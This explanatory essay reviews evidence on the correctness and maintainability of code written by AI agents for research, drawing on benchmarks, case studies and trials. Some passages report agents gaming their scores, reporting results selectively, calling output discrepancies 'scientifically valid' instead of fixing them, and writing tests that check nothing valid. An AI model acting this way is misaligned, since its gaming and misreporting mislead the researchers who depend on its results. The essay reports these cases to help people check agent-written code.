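Agents can produce the same faults in large numbers. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) summarises a 2025 evaluation by Luo and colleagues of two open-source "AI Scientist" systems, which automate research through to a written paper. Luo and colleagues found data leakage, misused metrics, a preference for benchmarks that favoured the system's method, and selective reporting of results after the fact. They needed the code and the logs of the whole process to detect these problems, which readers of the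 finished papers could easily miss. A group that deletes its agents' logs therefore loses evidence it may need later.

But agents sometimes report such problems. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a report on a self-improving research agent, describes several runs in which agents pointed out mistakes in the human operator's evaluation files. Two agents reported that a checking program crashed because it contained unfilled placeholders, and another noticed that two benchmark files were identical. Agents also gamed their scores in four incidents, and in two of them they had described the exploit in their notes before the operator spotted it in the results. Reading an agent's notes is therefore worth a few minutes, although it would not have been enough in the other two incidents.

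AI reviewers can also help find these errors. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), agents reviewing statistical analyses caught code that human reviewers had missed, which ran but computed the wrong quantity. Some analyses loaded data in reverse date order or dropped observations without warning. Others used 365 trading days a year instead of about 252. The agents' findings overlapped little with the human reviewers' findings, so there is good reason to use both.

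### Passing the visible tests

When an agent can see the tests, a test suite gives less protection than it seems to. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *SWE-bench Science* with 119 tasks from 98 scientific codebases. Agents could use public tests while they worked, and the researchers then ran hidden tests that changed the data sizes, boundary conditions or order of inputs.

In the August 2026 results, Claude Opus 5 averaged 96.64% on the public tests but passed every hidden test on only 47.90% of tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a perfect public score and fully solved 42.02%. A task counts as unsolved if the patch fails even one hidden test, and the hidden tests were designed to cover difficult cases, so these figures don't mean that half of agent-written patches give wrong answers in ordinary use. Claude Opus 5 passed about 75% of the hidden tests on average. Still, a researcher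 could have learned very little from its public score about which patches to trust.

Xu and colleagues sorted Claude Opus 5's 62 failures by cause. In 24, the patch was based on a wrong or incomplete scientific idea. Another 21 patches fixed one part of a program but not the parts that depended on it, and 11 worked for the visible case but not for other cases governed by the same principle. Two treated only the symptom, and the remaining four runs never finished.

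In one task, the agent has to repair a fault taken from bedtools, a widely used genomics program. The code stopped reading a database as soon as a second file ended, so a statistical test used incomplete counts. This is much the same error as the skipped contracts.

*AInsteinBench* (2025) covers 244 tasks from six large scientific codebases. Claude 4.5 Opus had the best score in December 2025, at 44.0%, and solved 30.2% of the hardest tasks. Some failed patches looked reasonable line by line but broke a physical law, such as one that did not conserve the number of electrons. In a relativity simulation, a model got a mathematical limit wrong and left out an absolute value. Correcting two lines made the results accurate. The codebases' own tests can also accept a scientifically invalid fix or reject a valid one.

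Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0% on a newer set of 70 scientific tasks from Terminal-Bench, published in 2026. The tasks differ, so this doesn't mean that agents have become worse at science. The overall score also doesn't separate programs that crashed from those that ran but produced wrong results.

These benchmarks most closely resemble shared libraries and established scientific packages. One-off scripts have fewer parts to break, but they tend to have no tests.

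### OpenAI's field report

In the eight projects covered by OpenAI's July 2026 field report (Li and colleagues), contributors kept checking the code after its tests passed. They found changed numerical defaults, cases that the new code skipped without warning, and other faults that still produced plausible output.

HelixForge, which inserts known mutations into real DNA data, at first mishandled overlapping edits and produced believable but wrong genomes. Its developers made the program stop with a clear error whenever it couldn't make an edit safely. Philip Ewels, who used agents to combine 15 quality-control tools into one program called RustQC, also had to push the agents to make errors "fail loudly". They tended to describe small differences from the original output as "scientifically valid" instead of removing them. Ewels had a first version within days, but matching the original tools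 took another month.

That month is evidence of where the time goes, but it doesn't make the project a failure. RustQC took 15 minutes to do a job that had taken the old tools more than 15 hours, and Ewels thought rewriting all those tools by hand would have been an enormous task.

The checks can also be wrong. In svb, a data-compression library, the agent wrote tests that passed but did not test anything valid, and the developer caught the faults by reading the code. In HelixForge, a flawed audit reported a problem that did not exist, and the agent changed correct code in response.

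The report can't show how common any of this is, because Li and colleagues collected the cases after people had finished the work, without a common protocol, and did not reproduce every result. Contributors' estimates of the time saved were mostly impressions. OpenAI staff wrote or co-wrote three of the eight cases. The detailed accounts of faults are more convincing than the general enthusiasm, since contributors had little reason to invent errors in their own projects.

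### Reading an agreement rate

The program rustar-aligner is a rewrite of the RNA-matching program STAR in the language Rust. On 10,000 short yeast RNA sequences, called reads, the two programs agreed on 99.815% of single-end reads and 99.883% of paired-end reads, which come from both ends of a fragment. The comparison allowed for ties, where STAR chooses at random between equally good positions.

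These rates are good evidence that the rewrite reproduces STAR's main behaviour on this data. They don't show that STAR is right, or that agreement would be as high in other organisms. Yeast is a fairly easy test because few of its genes contain the gaps that make human RNA hard to place.

The rates also don't indicate where in the genome the disagreements fall. A disagreement of 0.185% would be about 344,000 reads in a dataset of 186 million, the size Ewels used to test RustQC. These would hardly matter if they were scattered across the genome, but if they all fell in a few related genes, they could make patients appear to differ when they don't.

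An agreement rate covers only the properties that somebody chose to compare. The developers compared five, including each read's position and the confidence of the match. When they ran the program in a full analysis pipeline, they found faults in other properties. The program had added 33 to the quality scores, which doubled the reported average, and had dropped fields that a later program needed to estimate gene activity.

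At about 90% agreement the agent got stuck, because several faults overlapped and fixing any one of them made the test results worse. The developers let it add debugging output to both programs and trace individual reads to the point where the programs diverged. One recurring fault was a `>=` where STAR has `>`, which changed the result only when two values were equal.

### Who looks after a cheap rewrite

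Someone has to keep checking the code after its release. Li and colleagues worry that agents make rewriting software so easy that a field could end up with several versions of the same tool, none of which has had enough expert attention to be trusted. Users would then get different results depending on which version they picked.

The projects dealt with this in different ways. The maintainers of MHCflurry and cyvcf2, a library for reading genetic data, merged the changes into the original software. Scverse, a community group, took over the rewrite of STAR, which was unmaintained. FastQC's developer didn't want a Rust version to replace his Java program, so Ewels moved the speed improvements for that quality-control tool into the original. In its summary of the report, OpenAI recommends that any separate version have a clear owner and a credible maintenance plan. That seems a sensible minimum,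 but the projects are too recent to show whether the new owners will stay.

### Two hidden faults in bayesm

The bayesm case is the clearest example of why agreement with an existing program may not be enough to show that code is correct. bayesm is an R package that researchers use to study consumer choices. It estimates quantities such as how strongly price affects a purchase, and it expresses the uncertainty by drawing thousands of plausible values for each quantity. These values come from the posterior distribution, and the code that draws them is called a sampler.

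GPT-5.2 rewrote much of the package in Rust with less than five hours of prompting and guidance from engineers. In the main comparison, the rewrite ran at least 2.31 times as fast as the original. Each of its average estimates differed from the original's by no more than a quarter of the posterior's standard deviation, the limit set by the test.

The agent then added Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a kind of sampler that the original package doesn't have, and NUTS, a version of HMC that chooses its own path lengths. Both move through the possible values in steps, which need to be larger for quantities with wide posteriors and smaller for those with narrow ones. A setting called the mass matrix controls the relative step sizes.

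The agent's code returned one divided by the variance of each quantity instead of the variance itself. For a quantity with a variance of 81, for example, the function returned 1/81, so the sampler took small steps where it should have taken its largest.

The new samplers still passed the agreement test on the first two problems. The posteriors in those problems were all of similar width, so the inversion changed every step by about the same factor, and an automatic adjustment to the overall step size cancelled the change. The fault appeared only when the developers tried a model in which one quantity's posterior was about nine times wider than the others. The sampler barely moved along that quantity and failed the standard convergence checks. A more varied set of test problems would have exposed the fault sooner.

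A second fault lay in the way NUTS built its path through the possible values. It biased an estimate of how much preferences vary between people, but the agreement test compared only average preferences. The developers found the fault with simulation-based calibration, which checks a method on synthetic data with known answers:

1. Draw a "true" value from the model's prior, the range of values it considers plausible before seeing any data.
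2. Use that value to generate a synthetic dataset.
3. Run the sampler on the dataset without giving it the true value.
4. Count how many of the sampler's draws fall below the true value. This count is its rank.
5. Repeat the process hundreds of times and plot the ranks.

Given the synthetic data y, the true value θ is a random draw from the posterior p(θ | y) because of how both were generated. A correct sampler draws from the same distribution, so if it makes 99 independent draws, the true value's rank (the number of draws below it) is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. Over 1,000 repetitions, about 100 ranks should fall in each tenth of that range. If 60 fall in the lowest tenth and 140 in the highest, the sampler's values are too low.

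The plot of ranks for the faulty NUTS code was tilted. After the developers corrected the path calculation, the ranks were consistent with an even spread. They then tested every corrected sampler this way, with 500 to 1,000 repetitions per model, and found no further bias. However, calibration tests only the quantities whose ranks someone plots, and it can't show whether the model describes real shoppers well.

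In another extension, which let preferences depend on people's characteristics in more complicated ways, the agent replaced an adjustment that varied between estimates with one fixed number. The extension's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with those of the original program, but 11 of 14 average estimates were outside the agreed tolerance. Correlation ignores differences in scale, so predictions that were all half the correct size would have a correlation of 1.

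The basic rewrite went better than the extensions because the original package provided an answer to check each function against. New research methods are more like the extensions, so this result is discouraging for anyone who plans to rely on agreement tests alone.

### Four checks in order of cost

The cheapest useful check is an invariant, a property that must hold whatever the answer turns out to be. In the document example, it is one line after the loop:

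```python
assert total == len(paths)
```

Research code can check invariants, which are conditions that must hold if the code is correct, and stop when one fails. For example, it can check that it hasn't skipped a file, that no document appears in both the training and test sets, and that changing the order of the test examples doesn't change the accuracy. In physics code, energy or the number of particles may have to stay constant. These checks take minutes to write and can run every time the code does. They won't catch errors that don't break an invariant, such as loading 1,000 documents and 1,000 labels with the labels in the wrong order.

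A small test case worked out by hand can catch the shuffled labels. The researcher might choose ten documents, including a contract, an empty file and a very long page, and write down the correct label for each. They then calculate the expected score for a fixed set of predictions and compare it with the program's output. This might take an hour. They should work out the answers without help from the agent that wrote the code, because the agent could repeat its mistake in the test. Ten documents won't reveal every problem, and Ewels found that many unusual cases appeared only in full-sized real datasets.

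Comparing the code with a reference implementation takes longer, perhaps days or weeks for a large package. The reference could be the group's old script, a published result or an independently written program. The group should set the tolerance before looking at the results, compare individual predictions as well as averages, and then examine the disagreements, as rustar-aligner's developers did. Perfect agreement is suspicious when the new code should have changed something, as it was with GPT-5's unused extension. The comparison also can't reveal a mistake that both programs share.

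For a new method with no reference, the remaining option is synthetic data with known answers. A group can plant an effect of known size in artificial data and see whether its analysis recovers it. It can also replace all the labels with random ones before running the full pipeline. If a classifier with ten equally common classes still scores well above 10% on the test set, information about the test labels is probably leaking into training. Full simulation-based calibration usually takes the most computation because it needs hundreds of runs, so it makes most sense for statistical methods that many later results will depend on. How much checking is worthwhile depends partly on how much time and computation a bad run would waste, but even a quick script needs an invariant and a hand-checked case if its result is going into a paper.

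## Testing whether AI-written code costs more to change

Interest on technical debt is the extra time someone spends on a later change, whereas churn, duplication and silent errors are properties of the code. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviews 24 empirical studies and finds reports of both better and worse code, but the studies' tasks and metrics vary so much that the results are hard to combine.

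Counting later changes doesn't settle the question either. Mao and colleagues found that AI-written code received more follow-up work than human code over 90 days, whereas *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) reports fewer and smaller changes to agent-written files than to human-written ones. Rarely changed code may be stable, but it may also be unused, or avoided because people can't follow it. Neither count includes how long each change took.

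A direct test would measure how long the code takes to change. Suppose 40 researchers write the same data loader, and a coin toss determines who may use an AI agent. Each loader is then randomly assigned to a newcomer, who must add support for the same new file format. If the newcomers take longer with the AI-assisted loaders, the extra time is the interest on the technical debt. Without the coin toss, the groups might differ because stronger programmers prefer or avoid agents.

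### A trial with 151 developers

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran something close to this experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The starting code was a recipe-search website with about 2,000 lines of deliberately mediocre Java and a planted bug. In the first phase, participants produced 76 solutions that added a filter for total cooking time, about half of them with AI assistance. In the second phase, 75 new people each received one of these solutions at random and added a filter for cost per serving without AI.

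The median time to finish the first task was 30.7% shorter for AI users than for those without AI. The researchers had put people who already preferred AI into the AI group, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the people. However, the group without AI had more advanced Java programmers, which should have made the gap smaller.

The newcomers' results were similar whichever kind of code they received.

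| Newcomers' results | AI-assisted code | Unassisted code |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| 95% interval for the median | 106–180 minutes | 118–210 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth score (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Self-rated productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. However, CodeHealth, a maintainability score from the company CodeScene, was 0.10 points higher when the original developer habitually used AI. This effect was small but statistically reliable.

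The lack of a significant difference in time is weak evidence that there is no difference. The researchers calculated that they needed 128 newcomers to detect a medium-sized effect, but they had 75. After adjusting for Java skill and interruptions, they estimated that changes to habitual AI users' code took about 12% less time, with a 95% interval from 45% less to 32% more.

That interval runs from a slowdown to a speedup. If a change to unassisted code takes 173 minutes, the bad end of the interval adds about 55 minutes, enough to cancel a 30.7% saving on a three-hour feature. At the good end, the newcomer saves another 77 minutes. When the researchers started their model from an optimistic assumption about AI, the estimate became a clear speedup of 28%. They took this dependence on the starting assumption as a sign that they had too little data.

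The times were also noisy. About half of all participants took breaks, and the researchers mostly replaced their recorded times with the participants' own estimates, to the nearest half hour. The instructions didn't specify how much tidying to do. One newcomer spent 13 hours on the task, and another said the actual code changes had probably taken less than five minutes.

Four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, one of them 10,788, while nobody without AI added more than 660. AI-assisted solutions were not typically longer, however, with a median of 123 added lines against 166 for the others. The two largest solutions also had the highest CodeHealth scores. A score averaged over files can't show that a project has several times more code than it needs, and Borg and colleagues call this kind of bloat a bigger concern than the quality of individual files.

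Borg and colleagues also excluded solutions that failed the acceptance tests, so every newcomer started from a program that appeared to work. This was a sensible way to study readability, but it meant the trial couldn't measure the problems caused by inheriting a hidden error.

The result has other limits for research groups. The participants worked between October 2024 and January 2025, mostly with Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none of them handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The application was small, and the newcomers made only one change. The closest equivalent in research is a small shared library with some tests. A data pipeline whose effects appear only after a long training run is much less similar.

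Borg works for CodeScene, and three co-authors work for Equal Experts, a consultancy whose services include AI-accelerated software delivery. The most important result, completion time, doesn't depend on CodeScene's product, so CodeScene's commercial interest is less likely to have biased it than the CodeHealth scores.

### Agents working from their own earlier changes

Agents now make many of the later changes too, and researchers can run an agent on the same task as often as they like. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, used this to make a closer comparison than is practical with people. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had agents attempt each later change twice:

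1. Starting from the code that the project's developers had written for the earlier changes.
2. Starting from the code that the same agent had written for those changes.

The task, agent and tests were the same both times, so a consistent gap must come from the inherited code. The researchers tested five coding systems with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, across 1,996 pairs.

Agents' completion rate on new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. When the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. The gap in completion rate on new tasks widened from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third.

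Most of this loss came from errors already in the code. In about two-thirds of cases, the agent's starting code failed at least one test from an earlier change. Agents hardly ever repaired these faults, and only 1.9% of such cases ended with every test passing, compared with 23.7% for the same tasks on the developers' code. Some of that gap is automatic, because an inherited failure counts against the agent until the agent fixes it. But the agents' completion rate on the new tasks was also 7.6 percentage points lower.

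When the agent's earlier code passed all its tests, the disadvantage largely disappeared. Agents then satisfied all the tests in 56.6% of cases when starting from their own code and 54.3% when starting from the developers'. On the new task alone, they did 1.4 points worse with their own code, with an interval from 4.0 points worse to 1.1 better, so a small disadvantage is still possible. When both attempts succeeded, they used about the same number of tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write and providers charge for.

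In one of the failures, an error spread from one task to the next. An agent had to add a function that let unidiff, a Python library that reads lists of code changes, accept text directly. The agent split the text into lines and lost the line endings, which made the tests fail. Its next task was to make another part of the library accept text, and it found its own faulty method in the code and reused it. The equivalent in research code would be a new evaluation script that copies the loop that skips unreadable contracts.

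The agents never saw the tests, so they could not tell what they had broken. Their task was therefore harder than work on a well-tested product, where an agent can run the full test suite before it finishes. But the conditions were quite close to those in ordinary research code, which often has no tests for the newest feature.

Pan and colleagues conclude that people should protect earlier tests instead of reviewing agent code for style or structure. The results support the advice about tests but are too limited to justify dismissing structure. The typical change took the developers 17 lines in one file, which gives an agent little opportunity to make a bad design decision. The code that passed its tests also came disproportionately from easier tasks. The researchers had only 36 cases in which code that passed its tests led to a failure that the developers' version avoided, so their search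 for structural causes could easily have missed one.

One of those cases involved crontab, a Python library for reading schedules. A developer had made the library work with Python 3 by defining some missing names once for a whole module. The agent instead edited only the lines that needed them, and its version passed the tests for that change and the next. Later code from the project relied on the shared definitions, so 8 of 10 tests failed when that code was added to the agent's version. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because the project's developers had written the later code to fit their own solution. But it shows that a narrow fix can pass every current test and still leave work for later.

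*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion from a similar design. Across several frontier models and benchmarks, agents did worse on a later task when they built on agent code than when they built on human code. The clearest predictors of these failures were subtle differences in input validation and error handling. In one example, both versions passed the tests for the original task, but only the agent's version failed after the next change.

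The two studies disagree about how safe it is to build on agent code that passes its tests, but they may agree on the cause. How a program handles a missing file or an empty field is part of its behaviour, and tests often don't cover it. Two loaders can pass the same ten tests even if only one of them stops on a corrupt file, and that difference affects whoever builds on the code next. For research code, this is a reason to test bad inputs as well as good ones before treating an agent's code as equal to a colleague's.

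### Whether tidy code saves agents work

An experiment by SonarSource, which sells the static analysis tool SonarQube, separates the effects of untidy code from those of errors. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of codebases in Java and Python. The two versions in each pair behaved the same, but one had far fewer SonarQube alerts and usually simpler code. For three pairs, agents added duplication, dead code and tangled functions to a clean private SonarSource codebase. For the other three, agents cleaned up a public project.

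The researchers then wrote 33 tasks and had Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, attempt each one ten times on each version, for a total of 660 trials. The task descriptions named no files, so the agent had to find the relevant ones itself.

The agent passed nearly the same share of hidden tests on clean code (91.3%) as on messy code (92.1%). On clean code, it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The effect depended on the kind of task.

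| Task | Change in tokens read on clean code | Change in return visits to edited files |
|---|---|---|
| Spans several modules (14 tasks) | −10.7% | −50.8% |
| Passes through one very complex function or class (13) | +1.8% | −20.2% |
| Control task in code that is the same in both versions (6) | +3.8% | −75.0% |

The control tasks give an idea of the noise. They should have used the same number of tokens on both versions of the code, but their token use differed by 3.8%, more than half the overall effect. The 75% drop in their return visits came from three rereadings in a single task. Across repeated runs of the same task on the same code, the highest token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. Of the 27 main tasks, 16 used fewer tokens on the clean version and 11 used more.

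Two examples help explain the mixed results. In BCEL, a Java library for analysing compiled programs, the cleanup replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that called named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In Genie, a system for launching computing jobs, the cleanup added helpers around a complicated function but left that function unchanged. The agent had more code to look through, and it read 8% more tokens.

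The differences in cleanliness were extreme. In one pair, the messy version had 2,825 alerts and the clean version had 94, but the agent wrote about 1% more tokens when working on the clean version. The AI and human code that Mao and colleagues compared differed by only a few alerts per 1,000 lines. A difference that small seems unlikely to slow an agent down noticeably.

SonarSource has a commercial interest in finding that clean code helps, and its own product defined what counted as clean. The researchers also chose tasks that ran through the areas where the two versions differed most. All of this should make an effect easier to find, so the modest result is fairly convincing. However, the study tested only one model, and only on single tasks. Small savings could add up over a year, or disappear as the agent's own changes made the clean version messier.

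CodeScene reports stronger links between quality and cost in real projects. Borg and colleagues cite earlier work by Borg and Adam Tornhill, CodeScene's founder, that linked low CodeHealth to higher maintenance costs and a greater risk of defects. CodeScene sells the CodeHealth score, so, like SonarSource, it has a commercial interest in the result. The link may also not be causal, because the most tangled files in a project often do its most difficult work and would take longer to change even if they were tidy. SonarSource's pairs avoid that problem because both versions of the program behave the same way. People may also benefit more from tidy code than agents do, since an agent can reread a long file in seconds.

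### What happens over many changes

Research scripts often grow through repeated requests to try one more variation. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this process with 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages. At each stage, an agent received a new specification and had to extend its own earlier program without seeing the previous conversation or the tests.

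The researchers tracked two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the concentration of a program's complexity in a few complicated functions. To calculate it, they gave each function a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so it rises with each branch. Erosion is the share of total weight in functions with a complexity above 10.

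Suppose an evaluation script has a main function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, so its weight is 20 × √100 = 200. Ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, add another 200. The main function has half the total weight, so erosion is 50%. A researcher then asks for a new scoring method. If the agent builds it into the main function, taking that function to a complexity of 30 and 144 lines, its weight rises to 360 and erosion rises to 64%. If the agent instead writes two new functions, each with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines, erosion falls to 44%.

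Agents usually did something like the former. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, without a helper function. Changing how the program read its options would have required the same edit in up to 14 places.

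Human-written code also erodes, but apparently more slowly. In 473 open-source Python repositories, erosion averaged 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents' programs, and it rose over time in 53% of the repositories. Orlanski and colleagues calculate that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs. That ratio is less reliable than the finding that the agents' code eroded faster, because a step for an agent was a whole new feature, while a step for a repository was the interval between two randomly chosen commits.

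The evidence that this decay made later changes more expensive is much weaker. The average cost of a stage rose 2.2-fold from the start of a problem to the end, but the programs were also getting bigger and had more requirements to satisfy, which would have made even well-structured programs more expensive to extend. The benchmark has no equivalent of Pan and colleagues' second starting point, so it can't separate the two causes.

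A test of different prompts gives a better clue. The researchers told some agents to avoid a list of sloppy habits and others to write a plan before coding. These are the results for GPT 5.5, the best model in the study.

| Instruction | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages that passed every test | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| Avoid sloppy code | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
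| Plan first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

Cutting erosion by more than half made the agent's later work neither cheaper nor more successful, which suggests that erosion was not a major obstacle. The drop in success was only 11 of 196 stages, so the tidier code may not have caused it, and some of the extra cost probably came from the tidying itself. Eight stages may also be too few for the benefits to appear. Even so, the result fits SonarSource's finding that code structure has only a modest effect on agents over short periods.

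Inherited errors lowered success rates because a stage passed only if the program also satisfied all the tests from earlier stages. Without that requirement, GPT 5.5's success rate rises from 14.8% to 28.1%. Every model failed at least once on each of the 36 problems. Newer models would probably do better, but a small early error would still make every later stage fail until somebody fixed it.

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) also tested agents on long-term software development. In each of its 48 tasks, an agent had to turn one release of an established Python project into the next, which meant changing 21 files on average. The best model completed 25% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 completed 22.9%, compared with 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of single bug reports and feature requests. Every task began with code from the project's human developers, so the low scores reflect the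 size of the job, not decay caused by the agents' earlier mistakes.

### The case that nobody has tested

None of these experiments had people change code that an agent had written largely on its own. In Borg and colleagues' experiment, newcomers worked on code from developers who had used AI as an assistant, and in the other trials, agents did the later work. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* found that people did about 83% of the maintenance on agent-written files, so the experiments probably left out the usual case.

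AI-written code could be harder for a person to change than for an agent. An agent reads unfamiliar code at the start of every session anyway, so it loses little if nobody remembers why a line is there. A person may have to reconstruct the reason before changing the line. Deciding whether it was safe to delete the 2,000-word document limit, for example, could take an afternoon, which neither a token count nor a pass rate would measure.

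A research group can run a small version of the missing trial. The group picks two modules of similar size and difficulty from its shared library, one written by an agent and one by a colleague, and recruits a few members who know neither module. Each person makes one comparable change to each module, and half start with the agent's. They record their total time and, separately, the time spent working out what the code is meant to do. Whoever sets the tasks also writes tests for the new behaviour in advance, so that a quick but wrong change doesn't count as a success. A trial with six people could detect a twofold difference, but Borg and colleagues' experience suggests that it would be unlikely to detect one of 10% or 20%.

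## Testing whether projects slow down after the first gains

A trial of single changes can miss problems that build up over months. To detect them, researchers have to follow whole projects after people start using an agent and estimate how much the same projects would have produced without it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) did this for 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It also estimated how much of the later decline in output came from technical debt.

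### How the comparison works

Cursor lets a project keep instructions for the AI in a configuration file. Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub for these files, kept projects with at least 10 stars, and treated the date a project first committed one as the date it adopted Cursor. Most adoptions fell between August 2024 and March 2025. For each month from January 2024 to August 2025, they counted commits and lines added, and used SonarQube to measure warnings, duplication and cognitive complexity.

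The typical project had three contributors and 209 commits and was about 17 months old, roughly the scale of a research group's shared library. But only 118 of the projects were mainly in Python, while 366 were in TypeScript, which people use mostly for web applications.

Growing projects may be more likely to try new tools, so a random set of other projects would make a poor comparison. The researchers estimated each project's probability of adopting Cursor from its age and recent activity. They then matched each adopter with up to three non-adopters that had a similar probability and the same main language. This technique, called propensity score matching, gave them 1,380 controls. Even after matching, the adopters had an average of 1,076 pull requests at the time of adoption, compared with 266 for the controls.

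Difference-in-differences deals with such gaps by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose the two groups add these numbers of lines in an average month:

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 1,000 | 1,800 | 80% |
| Controls | 800 | 1,200 | 50% |

Comparing the groups afterwards would attribute 600 lines to Cursor, but the adopters started with 200 more lines than the controls. Comparing the adopters with their own past would attribute 800 lines to it, but the controls grew too. Difference-in-differences assumes that without Cursor the adopters would have grown by 50%, like the controls, and reached 1,500 lines. They reached 1,800, so the estimated effect is 20%. He and colleagues use logarithms, which turn ratios into differences: ln 1.8 − ln 1.5 = 0.18, and e^0.18 is 1.2.

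Projects adopted Cursor in different months, so the researchers fitted a model to all the project-months without Cursor, including the adopters' months before they started using it. They used the model to predict how each adopter would have done later without Cursor, then averaged the differences between the predicted and actual results.

The assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor can't be tested directly. The researchers tested for divergence before adoption and found no significant sign of it on any of the five measures. That test can't detect a change that starts in the same month as adoption, such as when a team installs Cursor because it is about to build a large new feature.

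### A two-month burst and a lasting rise in complexity

These are the average effects over all the months after adoption.

| Measure | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% |

The increase in lines added shrank quickly, which the average doesn't show. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* estimates that projects that adopted Cursor added 281.3% more lines in the first month than they would have without it, and 48.4% more in the second. Commits were 55.4% above the expected level in the first month and 14.5% above it in the second. From the third month on, neither measure was significantly higher than expected without Cursor, but warnings and complexity stayed high.

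Output therefore returned to the controls' trend, and He and colleagues report no drop below it in the six months they tracked. A group used to the first month's pace would experience this as a slowdown, but over that period debt had not made the projects slower than they would have been without Cursor, and they still had the extra code.

The first month's figure is probably too high. A project could enter the sample as an adopter only if somebody committed a configuration file, so every adopter was active in its month of adoption, while a control could be idle. People also tend to set up new tools when they have a lot to do. Part of the decline may therefore reflect the end of an unusually busy month. When the researchers kept only months with at least 10 commits, the effects were weaker, but the pattern was the same.

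The rise in complexity needs similar care, because the measure is a total for the whole codebase and normally goes up as the code grows. In a second model that adjusts for codebase size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, so the extra warnings seem to come mainly from having more code, not from more flaws per line. With the same adjustment, complexity was still 9% higher than in comparable projects without Cursor.

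Whether warnings and complexity rise at all depends on the statistical method. As a check, He and colleagues used an alternative method from the economists Callaway and Sant'Anna, which analyses each month's adopters separately and adjusts only for what the projects were like before adoption. They again found a gain in lines added, of 53.6%, but the estimated changes in complexity (−3.8%) and warnings (−10.5%) were not statistically significant.

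He and colleagues suspect that the monthly groups, many with fewer than 100 projects, were too small to reveal a real effect. That can't be the full explanation, because the published standard errors give a 95% interval for complexity of about −23% to +20% under the alternative method, and the upper end is well short of the main estimate of 41.6%. They have sound reasons to prefer their main method, which makes better use of the data, but they also advise caution about the quality results. If complexity did not rise, it can't have slowed the projects down.

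In a sample of 195,010 individual warnings, the largest increases were in minor matters such as naming, leftover code and style. The largest proportional increase was in data science, from 2.1 new warnings per project per month before adoption to 13.4 after it. This category includes failing to set a random seed, which makes it impossible to repeat a run exactly. The sample has no control group, and a few projects with a lot of data analysis could account for the jump. Still, a research group can check its own scripts for missing seeds in minutes.

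### How much of the gain debt removed

To see whether complexity reduces later output, He and colleagues had to deal with influence in both directions. Complicated code may slow people down, but a busy month also adds complexity. They used a dynamic panel model, which relates each project's output to its own recent past. To limit the distortion from busy months, they estimated the effect of complexity using its values from two and three months earlier. In simplified form, the model is:

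ln(lines next month) = ρ × ln(lines this month) + 1.044 × Cursor − 0.718 × ln(complexity) + 0.869 × ln(codebase size) + other terms

Cursor is 1 for a project that has adopted the tool and 0 otherwise. The cost of the extra complexity follows in a few steps:

1. A 41.6% rise in complexity is 0.348 in logarithms.
2. Multiplying by −0.718 gives −0.25.
3. Since e^−0.25 is 0.78, the project adds about 22% fewer lines the next month.
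4. The Cursor term alone, e^1.044, multiplies lines added by 2.84.
5. Combining them gives 1.044 − 0.25 = 0.794, so the project still adds 2.2 times as many lines as it would without Cursor.

The extra complexity removes about a quarter of the gain in log terms. That is a substantial loss, but if technical debt were the only thing slowing these projects, they would have kept producing at more than twice their normal rate instead of returning to normal by the third month.

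Warnings have a coefficient of −0.588, so a 30.3% rise in them implies about 14% fewer lines. Adding this to the effect of complexity would count some debt twice, because complicated code triggers many of the warnings. Even with this double counting, the total would be less than 40% of the gain.

He et al. reach the same conclusion. They estimate that complexity would have to rise by more than 300%, or warnings by nearly 500%, to cancel Cursor's effect, and they consider that unlikely. Yet their abstract calls complexity and warnings "major factors driving long-term velocity slowdown", which is a stronger claim than their model supports.

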